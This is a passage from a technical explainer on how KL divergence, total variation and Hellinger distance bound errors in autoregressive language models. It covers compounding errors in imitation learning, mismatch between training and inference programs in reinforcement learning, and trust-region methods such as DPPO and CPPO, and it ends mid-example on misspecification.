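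The order in which a generator builds an object can affect the total divergence if that order varies. *Sampling Decisions* (Chertkov, Behjoo and Ahn, 2025) studies programs that build an object, such as a grid of magnetic spins, one component at a time, where many routes lead to the same finished object. It shows that, for two such programs, the KL divergence over complete routes equals the KL divergence over finished objects plus a nonnegative term that measures how differently the programs choose routes to the same object. When a program writes text from left to right, each text has exactly one route, so this term is zero.

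### Recovery does not reduce the total

If we cut every sequence off after $t$ tokens, the KL between the two prefix distributions is the sum of the first $t$ terms in the chain rule. No term is negative, so this KL never falls as the prefix grows. Zhu and colleagues use the same fact for sequences of unlimited length, where the partial sums rise towards the full KL.

Suppose a model writes a B as its first token with probability 0.01 instead of the data's 0.001, and its predictions match the data exactly from then on. The first token contributes 0.014 nats to the reverse KL and every later step contributes zero, so the KL between prefix distributions stays at 0.014 nats however long the text gets.

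The KL between the distributions of a *single* token, by contrast, shrinks with position. It is 0.014 nats at the first position, 0.0003 at the second, and about 0.000003 at the third, where the distribution of characters is almost the same as in the data. But the prefix still contains the first token, so whole texts still begin with a B more often than they should. Recovery makes the later terms of the total KL small but doesn't remove the earlier ones.

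The log-ratio of a single rollout can fall. In the original G/B model, each return from B to G lowers it by 2.2 nats, because the data make that move more often than the model does. But the model returns from B only 10% of the time, and the log-ratio rises by 2.2 nats the other 90%. On average it rises by 1.758 nats, which is the per-step KL.

Correcting an error can therefore restore a text's quality without removing what the error added to the total divergence. Suppose a model makes an arithmetic mistake, corrects it two lines later and reaches the right answer. If worked solutions in the data contain fewer such mistakes than the model's do, the divergence includes that difference, whether or not the mistake matters to readers.

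The identity from Chertkov and colleagues makes this precise if we treat the answer as the finished object and the text leading to it as the path. The KL over texts then equals the KL over answers plus a nonnegative term for differences in the text leading to them. Two models could therefore give the same answers equally often and still have a large sequence-level KL. For a user who reads only the answer, the sequence-level KL is an upper bound on the divergence, possibly a very loose one.

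### A small average allows a large error

A small sequence-level KL doesn't guarantee good predictions at every prefix. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) proves this with a counterexample. Suppose one prefix occurs with probability $\varepsilon$ and the per-step KL there is 1 nat, while the two distributions agree at every other prefix. The sequence-level KL is then $\varepsilon$, which shrinks toward zero as the prefix becomes rarer, while the largest per-step KL remains 1 nat. The same argument works with 100 nats or any larger value in place of 1, so no function of the sequence-level KL can bound the largest per-step KL.

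Li and colleagues needed the result because their guarantees for reinforcement learning depend on the largest per-step divergence. The program that generates text and the program that trains on it often compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, a tiny rounding difference can change which parts process the token. They give the example of a token with probability 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other, which implies a per-step KL of at least 5.9 nats even if the programs agree almost everywhere else.

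The average does limit how often large errors occur. Path sums are never negative, so if their average is 10⁻⁶ nats, at most one sequence in a million can have a path sum of 1 nat or more. This limit applies only to sequences from the source that supplied the prefixes. If the 10⁻⁶ is a forward KL, the prefixes came from the data, and rollouts might reach the bad prefix more often. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in probability to about 0.07 percentage points, but the prefix could still occur around 700 times as often in rollouts as in the data.

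### Where the divergence falls in real text

The G/B example has only two kinds of prefix, and we chose their errors by hand. For ordinary text, nobody can calculate the true next-token distribution, so researchers compare two models and treat one as the reference. In most such comparisons, the divergence is concentrated at a minority of positions.

*LightReasoner* (2025) compared a stronger and a weaker model on mathematical reasoning. The per-step KL was below 0.1 nats at 60% of tokens and above 0.4 nats at 20%, with spikes at arithmetic operations and logical transitions. It averaged 1.99 nats where the two models disagreed on the most likely token and 0.166 nats where they agreed.

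*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, on text generated by the trained version. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint and never exceeds $\log 2$. This divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions after training with SimpleRL, and at more than 83% after training with DAPO, which allows larger changes.

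The team then tested whether the remaining positions mattered. They let the original model generate, but drew tokens from the SimpleRL version at positions where the two diverged strongly. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, replacing 38 tokens per response, just under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. In the reverse experiment, inserting 29 of the original model's tokens per response eliminated the trained model's gain. The replacement tokens mostly looked reasonable to a reader.

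Not all divergence between language models is this sparse. In the same study, supervised fine-tuning, which uses the next-token loss, spread the changes over many more positions. Both comparisons measure how much training changed a model, not how far the model is from the data.

*TISD* (2026) measures something closer to the path sums defined above. The student is a language model that writes code, and the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution or an error message. The paper measures the reverse per-step KL along the student's failed attempts, so adding up the values gives a path sum with the teacher as $p$. The largest term made up 9% to 20% of the sum, depending on model size, and was 40 to 80 times the average term. The tenth-largest term made up less than 1% of the sum.

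The largest term was seldom at the bug. For the 8-billion-parameter student, about 70% of the largest terms were in comments, explanations or other text outside the code. Replacing only the token with the largest term with the teacher's preferred one repaired at most 1.7% of failures at any model size. But when the 8-billion-parameter student also rewrote everything after the replaced token, 18 of 181 failed attempts passed the tests, compared with 3 when it kept its own token and rewrote the rest. In one case, the replacement changed a variable name from `j` to `k`, and the student then chose a different algorithm that avoided the original bug. Smaller students gained little or nothing from the same change, so the benefit depends on what the student can do after the new prefix.

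A token that redirects the rest of a text in this way is often called a forking token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that single tokens can have this effect, and found that the likely outcome changed abruptly in many texts from GPT-3.5. Some of these changes occurred at tokens as unremarkable as a space.

However, a fork in one model's output need not add to the divergence between two models. Balsubramani generated 2,000 continuations of a list of opposites ("The opposite of hot is cold") with a small Qwen model. They split substantially at only two positions, where the list left the next word open. If $p$ and $q$ each choose between two continuations with probability 1/2, the choice may decide the whole text and still add nothing to the KL. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov et al., 2025) collects estimates that 5% to 10% of tokens are "key", but the main estimate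 measures dependence on distant context, a different property from forking or divergence.

Models can also diverge sharply over trivial choices. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for the positions where two models disagreed most relative to their uncertainty, and the examples included choices of mathematical formatting and Markdown headings. In *Visual-OPSD* (2026), the teacher had extra visual information, and the divergence fell on quantities, objects and spatial labels, with almost none on connecting words. Where the large terms fall depends on differences in the models' information or preferences.

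A larger path sum doesn't necessarily mean a worse text, either. In the *TISD* experiment with the 8-billion-parameter student, the rewritten endings passed the tests more often than the control endings, but their average per-step KL from the teacher was 2.37 times that of the original endings. The new token had led the student to prefixes where the student and teacher disagreed more.

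## How far an early error can spread

KL divergence measures every departure from the data, including harmless ones such as a renamed variable. The damage from an early error has to be measured separately, for example by counting wrong tokens or checking whether the final answer is right. Imitation learning researchers worked out how such damage can grow with sequence length before neural text generation became common, and most of their reasoning applies directly to autoregressive generation.

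### Generation as imitation learning

In Arora and colleagues' comparison with imitation learning, prefixes are states, tokens are actions, the data distribution $p$ is the expert, and the model $q$ is the learner. The simplest training method, behaviour cloning (teacher forcing, in the case of text), teaches the learner to predict the expert's actions in the states the expert visited.

In text generation, the next state is the current prefix plus one token, so a model and an expert that start from the same prefix can reach different prefixes only by choosing different tokens. In driving, the next state also depends on the road and on other drivers.

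*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that errors can compound under behaviour cloning, and bounds the extra cost by a term that grows with the square of the horizon $T$.

### Following the first mistake

We assume for now that each prefix has one right next token, that the expert always chooses it, and that each step has a loss between 0 and 1, which is always 0 for the expert. Until the model makes its first mistake, its prefix is one the expert would have written, so the error rate on data prefixes applies. After the mistake, the prefix may resemble nothing in the data. In the worst case, a first mistake at step $t$ leads to a loss of 1 at that step and every later one, for a total loss of $T-t+1$.

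Write $\varepsilon_t$ for the error rate at step $t$ on data prefixes. The first mistake happens at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$, so

$$\text{expected cost}\;\le\;T\varepsilon_1+(T-1)\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_T.$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* sets out the argument in this form. If the error rate is $\varepsilon$ at every step, the sum is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, or about $T^2\varepsilon/2$. For $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the sum is 5.05. If a mistake didn't change the error rate at later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\varepsilon=0.1$.

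Papers usually state the bound as $T^2\varepsilon$, which is twice as large because it allows for uneven error rates. Suppose the model errs 10% of the time at the first step and never again on data prefixes. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but the worst-case expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the 10% error rate is at the last step instead, the expected cost is 0.1.

The quadratic growth can occur in very simple tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula that Kääriäinen derived in 2006 for the expected number of mistakes in a sequence-prediction task:

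$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12.$$

With our numbers, this is 4.7. The formula holds exactly when the task is to write the letter A a hundred times and the model copies the previous letter but switches between A and B with probability 0.001. Given correct prefixes, the model gets one letter in a thousand wrong on average. In a rollout, the first switch makes every following letter wrong until a second switch undoes it.

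Ordinary text allows many good next tokens, so we define a "mistake" as a disagreement between $p$ and $q$ when their next tokens are drawn jointly, in a way that makes them agree as often as possible. The probability of a mistake is then the total variation distance at that prefix, and the argument still holds with this distance in place of the error rate. Li and colleagues prove the central step by induction, showing that if the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ after every prefix, the two prefix distributions at step $t$ are at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$ apart.

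### One score for the whole text

In many tasks, the whole text gets a single score, based on whether a maths answer is right, for example, or whether a program passes its tests. If that score is between 0 and 1, a mistake at any token can lower it by at most 1. The probability of at least one mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$, so the expected loss is also at most $T\varepsilon$. In the example, that's 0.1 instead of 5.

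The Ross–Bagnell bound is quadratic in $T$ because it multiplies two linear effects. A longer text has more chances for a first mistake and more steps for that mistake to spoil. Dividing the 5.05 by the maximum possible cost of 100 gives about 5%, a fraction that grows only linearly with $T$. So the bound gives no reason to think that the failure rate of long texts grows with the square of their length.

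Linear growth can still be a problem. Over 4,096 tokens, a model that departs from the expert with probability 0.001 per token has a 98% chance of departing at least once. How much this matters depends on how much a departure harms the output.

### What one wrong token costs an expert

Ross and colleagues measure how much one wrong action can add to the total loss. In their setup, the model writes up to some point, one wrong action is inserted, and the expert does everything after it. The largest expected increase in loss, compared with letting the expert choose that action too, is $u$. If the error is like drifting towards the kerb, the driver can steer back and $u$ is small, but if it is like driving off a bridge, $u$ may be as large as the number of steps left. A task is recoverable if $u$ stays small however long the sequence is.

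To see how $u$ enters the total, we can replace the expert with the model one token at a time. Let $J_t$ be the expected score, or the expected cost, when $q$ writes the first $t$ tokens and $p$ writes the rest. Then $J_0=J(p)$, $J_T=J(q)$, and

$$J(q)-J(p)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(J_t-J_{t-1}).$$

Neighbouring terms differ only in which distribution writes token $t$. The prefix comes from $q$ in both, and $p$ writes everything after the token in both. With $V_p(x_{\le t})$ for the expected total when $p$ continues after the first $t$ tokens, this gives

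$$J(q)-J(p)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim q}\Big[\sum_{x_t}\big(q(x_t\mid x_{<t})-p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)\,V_p(x_{\le t})\Big].$$

This is the performance-difference identity, usually credited to Kakade and Langford (2002). Like the chain rule for the reverse KL, it averages over model prefixes. But its terms can be negative, unlike those of the KL, so a good choice can make up for an earlier bad one.

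If the model errs at an average rate $\varepsilon_q$ on its own prefixes, and each error costs the expert at most $u$, the identity gives

$$J(q)\le J(p)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_q$$

for costs. With a fixed $\varepsilon_q$, the bound grows linearly if $u$ is constant and quadratically if $u$ grows in proportion to $T$.

But $\varepsilon_q$ is not the error rate on data prefixes. In the copying task, an expert writes A after any prefix, so one wrong letter adds exactly 1 to the number of mistakes when the expert continues, and $u=1$. The model's mistakes still grow quadratically (until they level off at half the letters), because its error rate rises from 0.1% on data prefixes to 4.7% on its own prefixes. Linear growth needs an expert that can recover and a model that has learned to do the same. This is why DAgger, Ross and colleagues' training method, collects the expert's actions in states that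 the learner reached.

The G/B example lies in between. If the data distribution takes over after an extra B, the excess probability of B shrinks to 9.9% of its size with every token, so there are on average $1/(1-0.099)=1.11$ extra Bs in total, including the first. Ross and colleagues give an expression of the same form for any process that forgets its past exponentially fast. If the original model continues instead, the total is $1/(1-0.89)=9.1$.

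The model's total variation distance from the data is 0.009 after a G and 0.8 after a B. The distance averages 0.074 over rollouts, and $1.11\times100\times0.074$ gives 8.3 extra B's, close to the true excess of 8.2. It averages only 0.0099 over data prefixes, for which the same calculation gives 1.1 extra B's.

### Recovery in language models

For real text, the expert is usually a stronger model. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how well a 4-billion-parameter teacher could finish maths solutions that a 1.7-billion-parameter student had started. For 150 correct and 150 incorrect student solutions, the teacher wrote 16 continuations from each of up to seven cutoff points per solution.

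On the correct solutions, the teacher reached the right answer at least 93% of the time from every cut. On the incorrect ones, its accuracy fell from 82% at the start to 29% at the last cut, counting only problems it could solve at least half the time when starting fresh. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the fall. The drop overstates the loss in a typical rollout because all these solutions failed, and it reflects the combined effect of hundreds of tokens rather than the effect of one.

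By the last cut, half of the teacher's failed continuations ended in the student's own wrong answer, up from 8% at the start. But when the teacher was asked to list the errors in the same prefixes, 73% to 81% of the errors it flagged were real, and that share didn't fall where its continuations did worst. So low recoverability describes what happens when the teacher simply continues writing, and doesn't mean that it can't recognize the mistake.

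A mistake can also set a model back much further than it would an expert. In an example from *PivotOPD* (2026), an agent in a simulated household has to fetch an egg but picks up a tomato. An expert would put it down and look for the egg, losing a few turns. The base model puts the tomato in the microwave and never finds the egg.

### Two programs with the same weights

Reinforcement learning for language models runs into the same change of prefixes. A model writes many responses, a checker scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. Let $p$ now be the distribution that generated the responses and $q$ the updated one. The performance-difference identity gives the exact change in expected reward, but it needs prefixes from $q$, and all the available text came from $p$. Training therefore uses a surrogate,

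$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}\Big[\sum_{x_t}\big(q(x_t\mid x_{<t})-p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)\,V_p(x_{\le t})\Big],$$

in which only the source of the prefixes has changed. The surrogate's error is whatever this change of prefixes adds or removes.

Even before the first update, $p$ and $q$ often differ slightly because of the mismatch between the sampling and training programs. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

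Rounding differences can matter even when no training is involved. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that reasoning models often have two nearly tied candidates for the next token, so rounding can determine which one greedy decoding picks, and the texts diverge from there. In the paper's tests, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the number and type of processors and the batch size.

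The effect can make a training run collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the sampling program wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", but at the word "that", the training program gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. The researchers built a sampling program whose probabilities match the training program's to the last bit, and trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with and without it. The reward on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with the ordinary sampler, but reached 0.534 with the matching one. Only the sampler differed, which is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse.

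*LongCat-Next* (2026) traced many collapses to a handful of tokens in a sequence, or just one. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and 0.01 in the training program, while the probabilities of the other tokens differed by about 0.001 on average. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found only small differences, consistent with rounding, in a model without expert routing. In a mixture-of-experts model, differences in which experts the two programs selected greatly increased the number of extreme cases.

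The standard remedy multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of its two probabilities. Yu and colleagues point out that this corrects the next-token distribution at the prefix that occurred, but not how often that prefix occurs. Correcting that too would require multiplying the ratios of all the earlier tokens, and even a single ratio is volatile. In their measurements, correcting single tokens exactly made the bound on the gradient's error more than twenty times as large as the corresponding bound without correction. Most methods therefore cap the ratio or drop extreme tokens, and accept some bias.

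Besides rounding, mismatch also arises because many systems let the sampler run on older weights while training continues. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) separated the two sources exactly. The mismatch from rounding stayed about the same size during training, but the mismatch from old weights grew because it biased each update, which widened the gap.

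A correction that works for one source of mismatch can fail for the other. On an arithmetic task, training without mismatch reached 46.5% accuracy. A method that subtracts the sampler's average gradient at each prefix matched this accuracy with a low-precision sampler but reached only 12.2% with a stale one. Some of the collapses also didn't show up in the KL measured on the sampler's prefixes, just as what happens after a B in the G/B example barely affects the average over data prefixes.

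### What a bound of 1,677 shows

In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues bound the surrogate's error for responses of $T=4096$ tokens, assuming a per-step KL of at most $\delta=0.0001$ at every prefix. By Pinsker's inequality, the per-step total variation distance is then at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}=0.0071$. The classical argument combines three facts:

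- With rewards between 0 and 1, the term in square brackets is at most 2 × 0.0071 in size.
- The prefix distributions at step $t$ are at most $(t-1)\times0.0071$ apart.
- Changing the distribution of prefixes changes the average of a quantity by at most twice its maximum size times the total variation distance.

The error at step $t$ is therefore at most $4(t-1)\,\delta/2$, and the sum over all steps is $T(T-1)\,\delta=1{,}677$.

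The second fact is the weak one because it allows a total variation distance of 29 by the last step, when the maximum possible is 1. Li and colleagues instead use the chain rule to bound the KL divergence of the whole prefix by $(t-1)\delta$, then apply Pinsker's inequality once. This limits the distance at the last step to 0.45 and the total error to $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\delta=35.0$. Their figure of 8.2 also assumes a sequence-level KL of 0.01, whereas the per-step limit alone would allow 0.41.

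The bounds of 35.0 and 8.2 limit the error of the surrogate $L$, which can exceed 1 even though the expected reward can't change by more than 1. If $L$ is larger than the bound, the reward must have improved, but $L$ can't be that large at these settings. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the term in square brackets is at most the total variation distance, so $L$ is at most 4096 × 0.0071 = 29, which is below 35.0. With a sequence-level KL of 0.01, $L$ is at most 4.5, which is below 8.2. Li and colleagues call their guarantee "non-vacuous", but neither bound is small enough to guarantee any improvement.

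A tighter limit helps less than one might hope. At $\delta=10^{-6}$ the 35.0 falls to 0.35, but the expected reward can then change by at most 0.045, so a surrogate gain large enough to trigger the guarantee would be mostly error.

A large bound also doesn't show that the update is dangerous. The reward is a single score for the whole text, so its expected value can't change by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions over texts. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to 0.45 under the per-step limit and to 0.07 if the sequence-level KL is 0.01. The assumptions behind the figure of 8.2 therefore rule out a fall in expected reward of more than 0.07.

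*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives another bound. For rewards between -1 and 1, it equals the surrogate minus four times the sum of the average per-step distances. This bound avoids the factor $T^2$, but it can never guarantee an improvement either, because the surrogate is at most half of the amount subtracted.

### Stricter limits for early tokens

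Qi and colleagues also rewrite the surrogate's error using only text from $p$. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio $q(x_t\mid x_{<t})/p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ and $R$ for the reward, the error to subtract from $L$ is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[R(x)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)\Big].$$

The product runs over the tokens after $t$, so this form shows how a change at one token interacts with the text after it. For the last token, the product is empty and equals 1, and the error is zero. For the first token, the product includes every later ratio.

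*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou et al., 2026) bounds this error by a sum in which the average distance at step $t$ has a weight proportional to $T-t$, the number of tokens still to come. In a 100-token text, the first token's weight is 99 times that of the second-to-last. Late tokens can still matter. The last one may be the digit that decides whether an answer is right, but the surrogate accounts for that effect correctly because no later prefix depends on it.

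Their method, CPPO, builds on DPPO, by Qi and colleagues. Standard methods limit the ratio $\rho_t$. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100 and triggers the limit. Lowering another's from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81 and may not trigger it, even though the probability changes by far more. DPPO instead limits the total variation distance, with the same threshold at every position. CPPO makes the threshold stricter for early tokens than for late ones. It also caps the weighted average distance over each prefix, so a response that has already drifted is allowed less further drift.

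Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models and tested them on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. The table gives average accuracy in percent at each method's best checkpoint. GRPO, a widely used method, limits ratios. TRM-Max, from Li and colleagues, discards a whole response if any token exceeds the KL limit.

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
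| TRM-Max | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

The comparison with DPPO is the most informative because both methods used the same distance measure and basic threshold. On the 1.7B model, position weighting and the prefix cap each beat DPPO on their own. Randomly shuffling the position thresholds gave lower accuracy than keeping them in the proper order. This is decent evidence that being strict early on helps, beyond any benefit from varying the thresholds.

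The theory behind CPPO supports loosening the threshold later in the text, but not the amount by which CPPO loosens it. The weight in the bound falls to zero by the end of the text, whereas CPPO's threshold loosens by only 25%. The bounds on the surrogate's error are also far larger than the maximum reward of 1. With the 1.7B model's threshold of 0.15 and responses of 8,000 tokens, they are about 2.9 million for uniform limits and 360,000 for CPPO.

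The gain over DPPO was largest, at 5.6 points, for the 30B model. This was the only model allowed 16,000 tokens per response, and Mao and colleagues suggest that early deviations had a longer suffix to affect. It was also the largest of the four models and the only mixture-of-experts model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effects of size and architecture.

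## What next-token training guarantees about whole sequences

In the usual account of exposure bias, teacher forcing leaves rollouts unconstrained because training never uses a model prefix. There is a good objection to this. Teacher forcing minimizes the forward sequence-level KL, and by Pinsker's inequality a small forward KL limits the total variation distance between rollouts and data. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, write out the consequence for any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the finished text. With $J$ for the average score,

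$$J(p)-J(q)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The right-hand side uses only data prefixes, even though the left-hand side compares data with rollouts. A low enough forward KL therefore guarantees good rollouts, whether or not the model learned to recover from mistakes.

### How much Pinsker's inequality settles

In the G/B example, the forward KL of 0.87 nats allows a total variation distance of up to 0.66. The exact distance is 0.58, so the bound isn't very loose here. The difference in how often rollouts and data contain a B accounts for 0.54 of that distance. The model's forward KL is less than 0.009 nats per token, yet more than half of its rollouts contain a B, which is rare in the data. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the bound gives no information once the forward KL averages 0.0005 nats per token.

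The forward KL also doesn't bound the reverse KL in general. Suppose a model samples from the data distribution with probability 0.99 and otherwise outputs one fixed string of 1,000 nonsense tokens. If each of those tokens has conditional probability $e^{-5}$ under the data distribution, the whole string has probability $e^{-5000}$. Every text is at least 0.99 times as likely under the model as under the data distribution, so the forward KL is at most $-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$ nats. The reverse KL is about 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 nats. Doubling the length of the nonsense string, with the same probability per token, roughly doubles the reverse KL but doesn't change the bound on the forward KL.

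A small forward KL limits how often rollouts go wrong, but not how improbable the bad ones are under the data distribution. If 1% of rollouts turn into nonsense, they lower the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.01, but their contribution to a loss summed over tokens grows with the length of the nonsense.

### Squared Hellinger distance

Most of the recent theory uses a third way to compare distributions, the squared Hellinger distance:

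$$D_H^2(p,q)=\sum_x\Big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\Big)^2=2-2\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}.$$

It runs from 0 to 2 and is the same in both directions. (Some authors halve it.) For the two imperfect models of "the cat …" in the first table of KL divergences, it is 0.17 for Model A and 0.21 for Model B, although each has an infinite KL in one direction. It never exceeds either KL, and it brackets the total variation distance:

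$$\tfrac12 D_H^2\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;D_H.$$

For whole sequences in the G/B example, $D_H^2$ is 0.68.

The Hellinger distance also makes it possible to say when the reverse KL can be large. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, quote an inequality from Yang and Barron: if no text is more than $W$ times as probable under $q$ as under $p$, then

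$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le(2+\log W)\,D_H^2.$$

For the nonsense string, $\log W$ is 4,995 and $D_H^2$ is 0.01, so the limit is 50.1 nats, almost exactly the true value. If each token's log-ratio has a fixed bound, $\log W$ can grow in proportion to $T$, and so can the gap between the two KLs.

### When the class contains the true distribution

Training chooses from a class of models, such as all the settings of one network's weights. Suppose the class has $M$ members and one of them is exactly $p$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use a standard result about maximum likelihood. After training on $n$ independent sequences, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

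$$D_H^2(p,\hat q)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(M/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\hat q$ is the trained model. The length $T$ does not appear.

The proof is short. Training returns a wrong model $q$ only if the training data are at least as probable under $q$ as under $p$, which means that the product of $\sqrt{q(x)/p(x)}$ over the $n$ sequences is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches 1 is at most its average. The sequences are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

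$$\Big(\sum_x p(x)\sqrt{\tfrac{q(x)}{p(x)}}\Big)^n=\Big(\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\Big)^n=\Big(1-\tfrac12D_H^2\Big)^n\le e^{-nD_H^2/2}.$$

There are at most $M$ wrong models, so the chance that any model beyond a distance $D_H^2$ gives the training data a higher likelihood than $p$ does is at most $M e^{-nD_H^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $D_H^2$ gives the bound. Each sequence counts as a single outcome, however many tokens it has.

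A model with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has $2^{16000}$ possible settings, so $\log M$ is 11,090. With a million training sequences and $\delta=0.01$, the bound on $D_H^2$ is 0.022. Then $D_H$ is at most 0.15, and no score between 0 and 1 can fall by more than 0.15 on average, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000. If each prefix has only one right next token, Foster and colleagues' sharper result limits the fall to $4D_H^2$, or 0.09.

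The same count gives no useful bound for a large language model. With 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, the bound on $D_H^2$ would fall to 1 only with about 155 billion training sequences. Counting settings greatly overstates how flexible a trained network is in practice, so the result matters more for how the error depends on $T$ than for the size of the bound.

### Why this doesn't contradict the quadratic bound

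Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound limits how much damage a model with a given error rate on data prefixes could do. The new result concerns whether training would produce such a model. In the copying task, where the right text is a hundred A's, the bad model switches letters with probability 0.001 at each step. Longer texts give it more chances to go wrong, but they also contain more evidence against it. It gives a correct sequence of 100 letters a probability of about 0.905, and 100 such sequences a probability of about $e^{-10}$. The model that never switches gives them a probability of 1, so maximum likelihood training would produce that model instead.

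For the model in the G/B example, the sum $\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)q(x)}$ is 0.66, so with only 20 training sequences, the chance that the model gives them at least as much probability as the true distribution does is at most 0.03%. Training is likely to return a model like this only when the model class doesn't contain the true distribution or when there is very little data.

Two further conditions matter. The size of the class must not grow with $T$, which usually means that the same weights serve every position, as they do in a transformer. If each position had its own weights and $M$ settings to choose from, the whole class would have $M^T$ members, and the bound would grow in proportion to $T$. The total score must also have a fixed range. For tasks with one right token at each prefix, Foster and colleagues' bounds on the lost score grow as follows:

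| | Shared weights | Separate weights for each position |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole text | independent of $T$ | $T$ |
| A score of up to 1 for every token | $T$ | $T^2$ |

The old quadratic growth remains only in the last cell. But ordinary text allows many next tokens, and Foster and colleagues prove that, with per-token scores, the lost score can then be as large as $T\sqrt{\log M/n}$. Keeping it below a fixed amount therefore requires a number of training sequences proportional to $T^2$, even with shared weights. As a fraction of the maximum score $T$, the loss is still independent of length. If one unusual token never changes the expert's expected total by more than a constant, the number of sequences needed falls to a multiple of $T$.

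Matching lower bounds also hold for methods that can ask the expert what to do after a prefix the model generated. When the model class contains the expert and all positions share weights, no such method improves on log-loss training for every class, though one can help for particular classes. For example, an expert's first move may be very hard to imitate while a correction at the second step is easy to learn.

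### Experiments on longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training an imitator with the same architecture as the expert, starting from new random weights, so the class of models it could learn included the expert. They rescaled the scores so that the expert averaged at most 1 at every length, then measured how far the imitator fell short of the expert.

In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, the shortfall hardly changed as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game Beamrider, it stayed level or shrank slightly. It may have shrunk because the number of training trajectories was fixed, so longer ones provided more actions to learn from. In a simple driving game with obstacles, the imitator did slightly worse as the course got longer.

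The results on the language task were less clear. A small GPT-2 model had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, scoring 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. For a fixed number of training strings, the imitator's shortfall *increased* as it had to write more symbols.

Foster and colleagues argue that this is consistent with their theory because longer strings need a more complex expert, which increases the effective size of the class. As evidence, they multiplied the norms of the expert's weight matrices, a rough measure of a network's complexity, and found that the logarithm of the product rose with length. It rose much less in the driving game, where performance also fell less. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't vary complexity while keeping length fixed. The walking and Atari results are cleaner tests of the theorem because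 the expert stayed the same at every length, but they are less relevant to text. For language, the theorem doesn't specify how quickly the task itself gets harder as length increases.

### When no model in the class is right

A network of fixed size probably can't represent the distribution of all text on the internet, and a small student usually can't match a large teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues study this case, called misspecification, in which a training method can at best find the model in the class closest to the target distribution. They find that ordinary next-token training can produce a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the target is larger than the closest model's by a factor proportional to $T$, even with unlimited data.

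A small example shows how this happens. There are two tokens, 0 and 1. On 99% of prompts, the data choose each token by a fair coin toss, and on the other 1% they always write 1. The class has two members:

- The *patchy* model tosses a fair coin on the common prompts, but gives 1 a probability of only 0.01 on the rare ones.
- The *biased* model is perfect on the rare prompts, but gives 1 a probability of 0.64 on the common ones.

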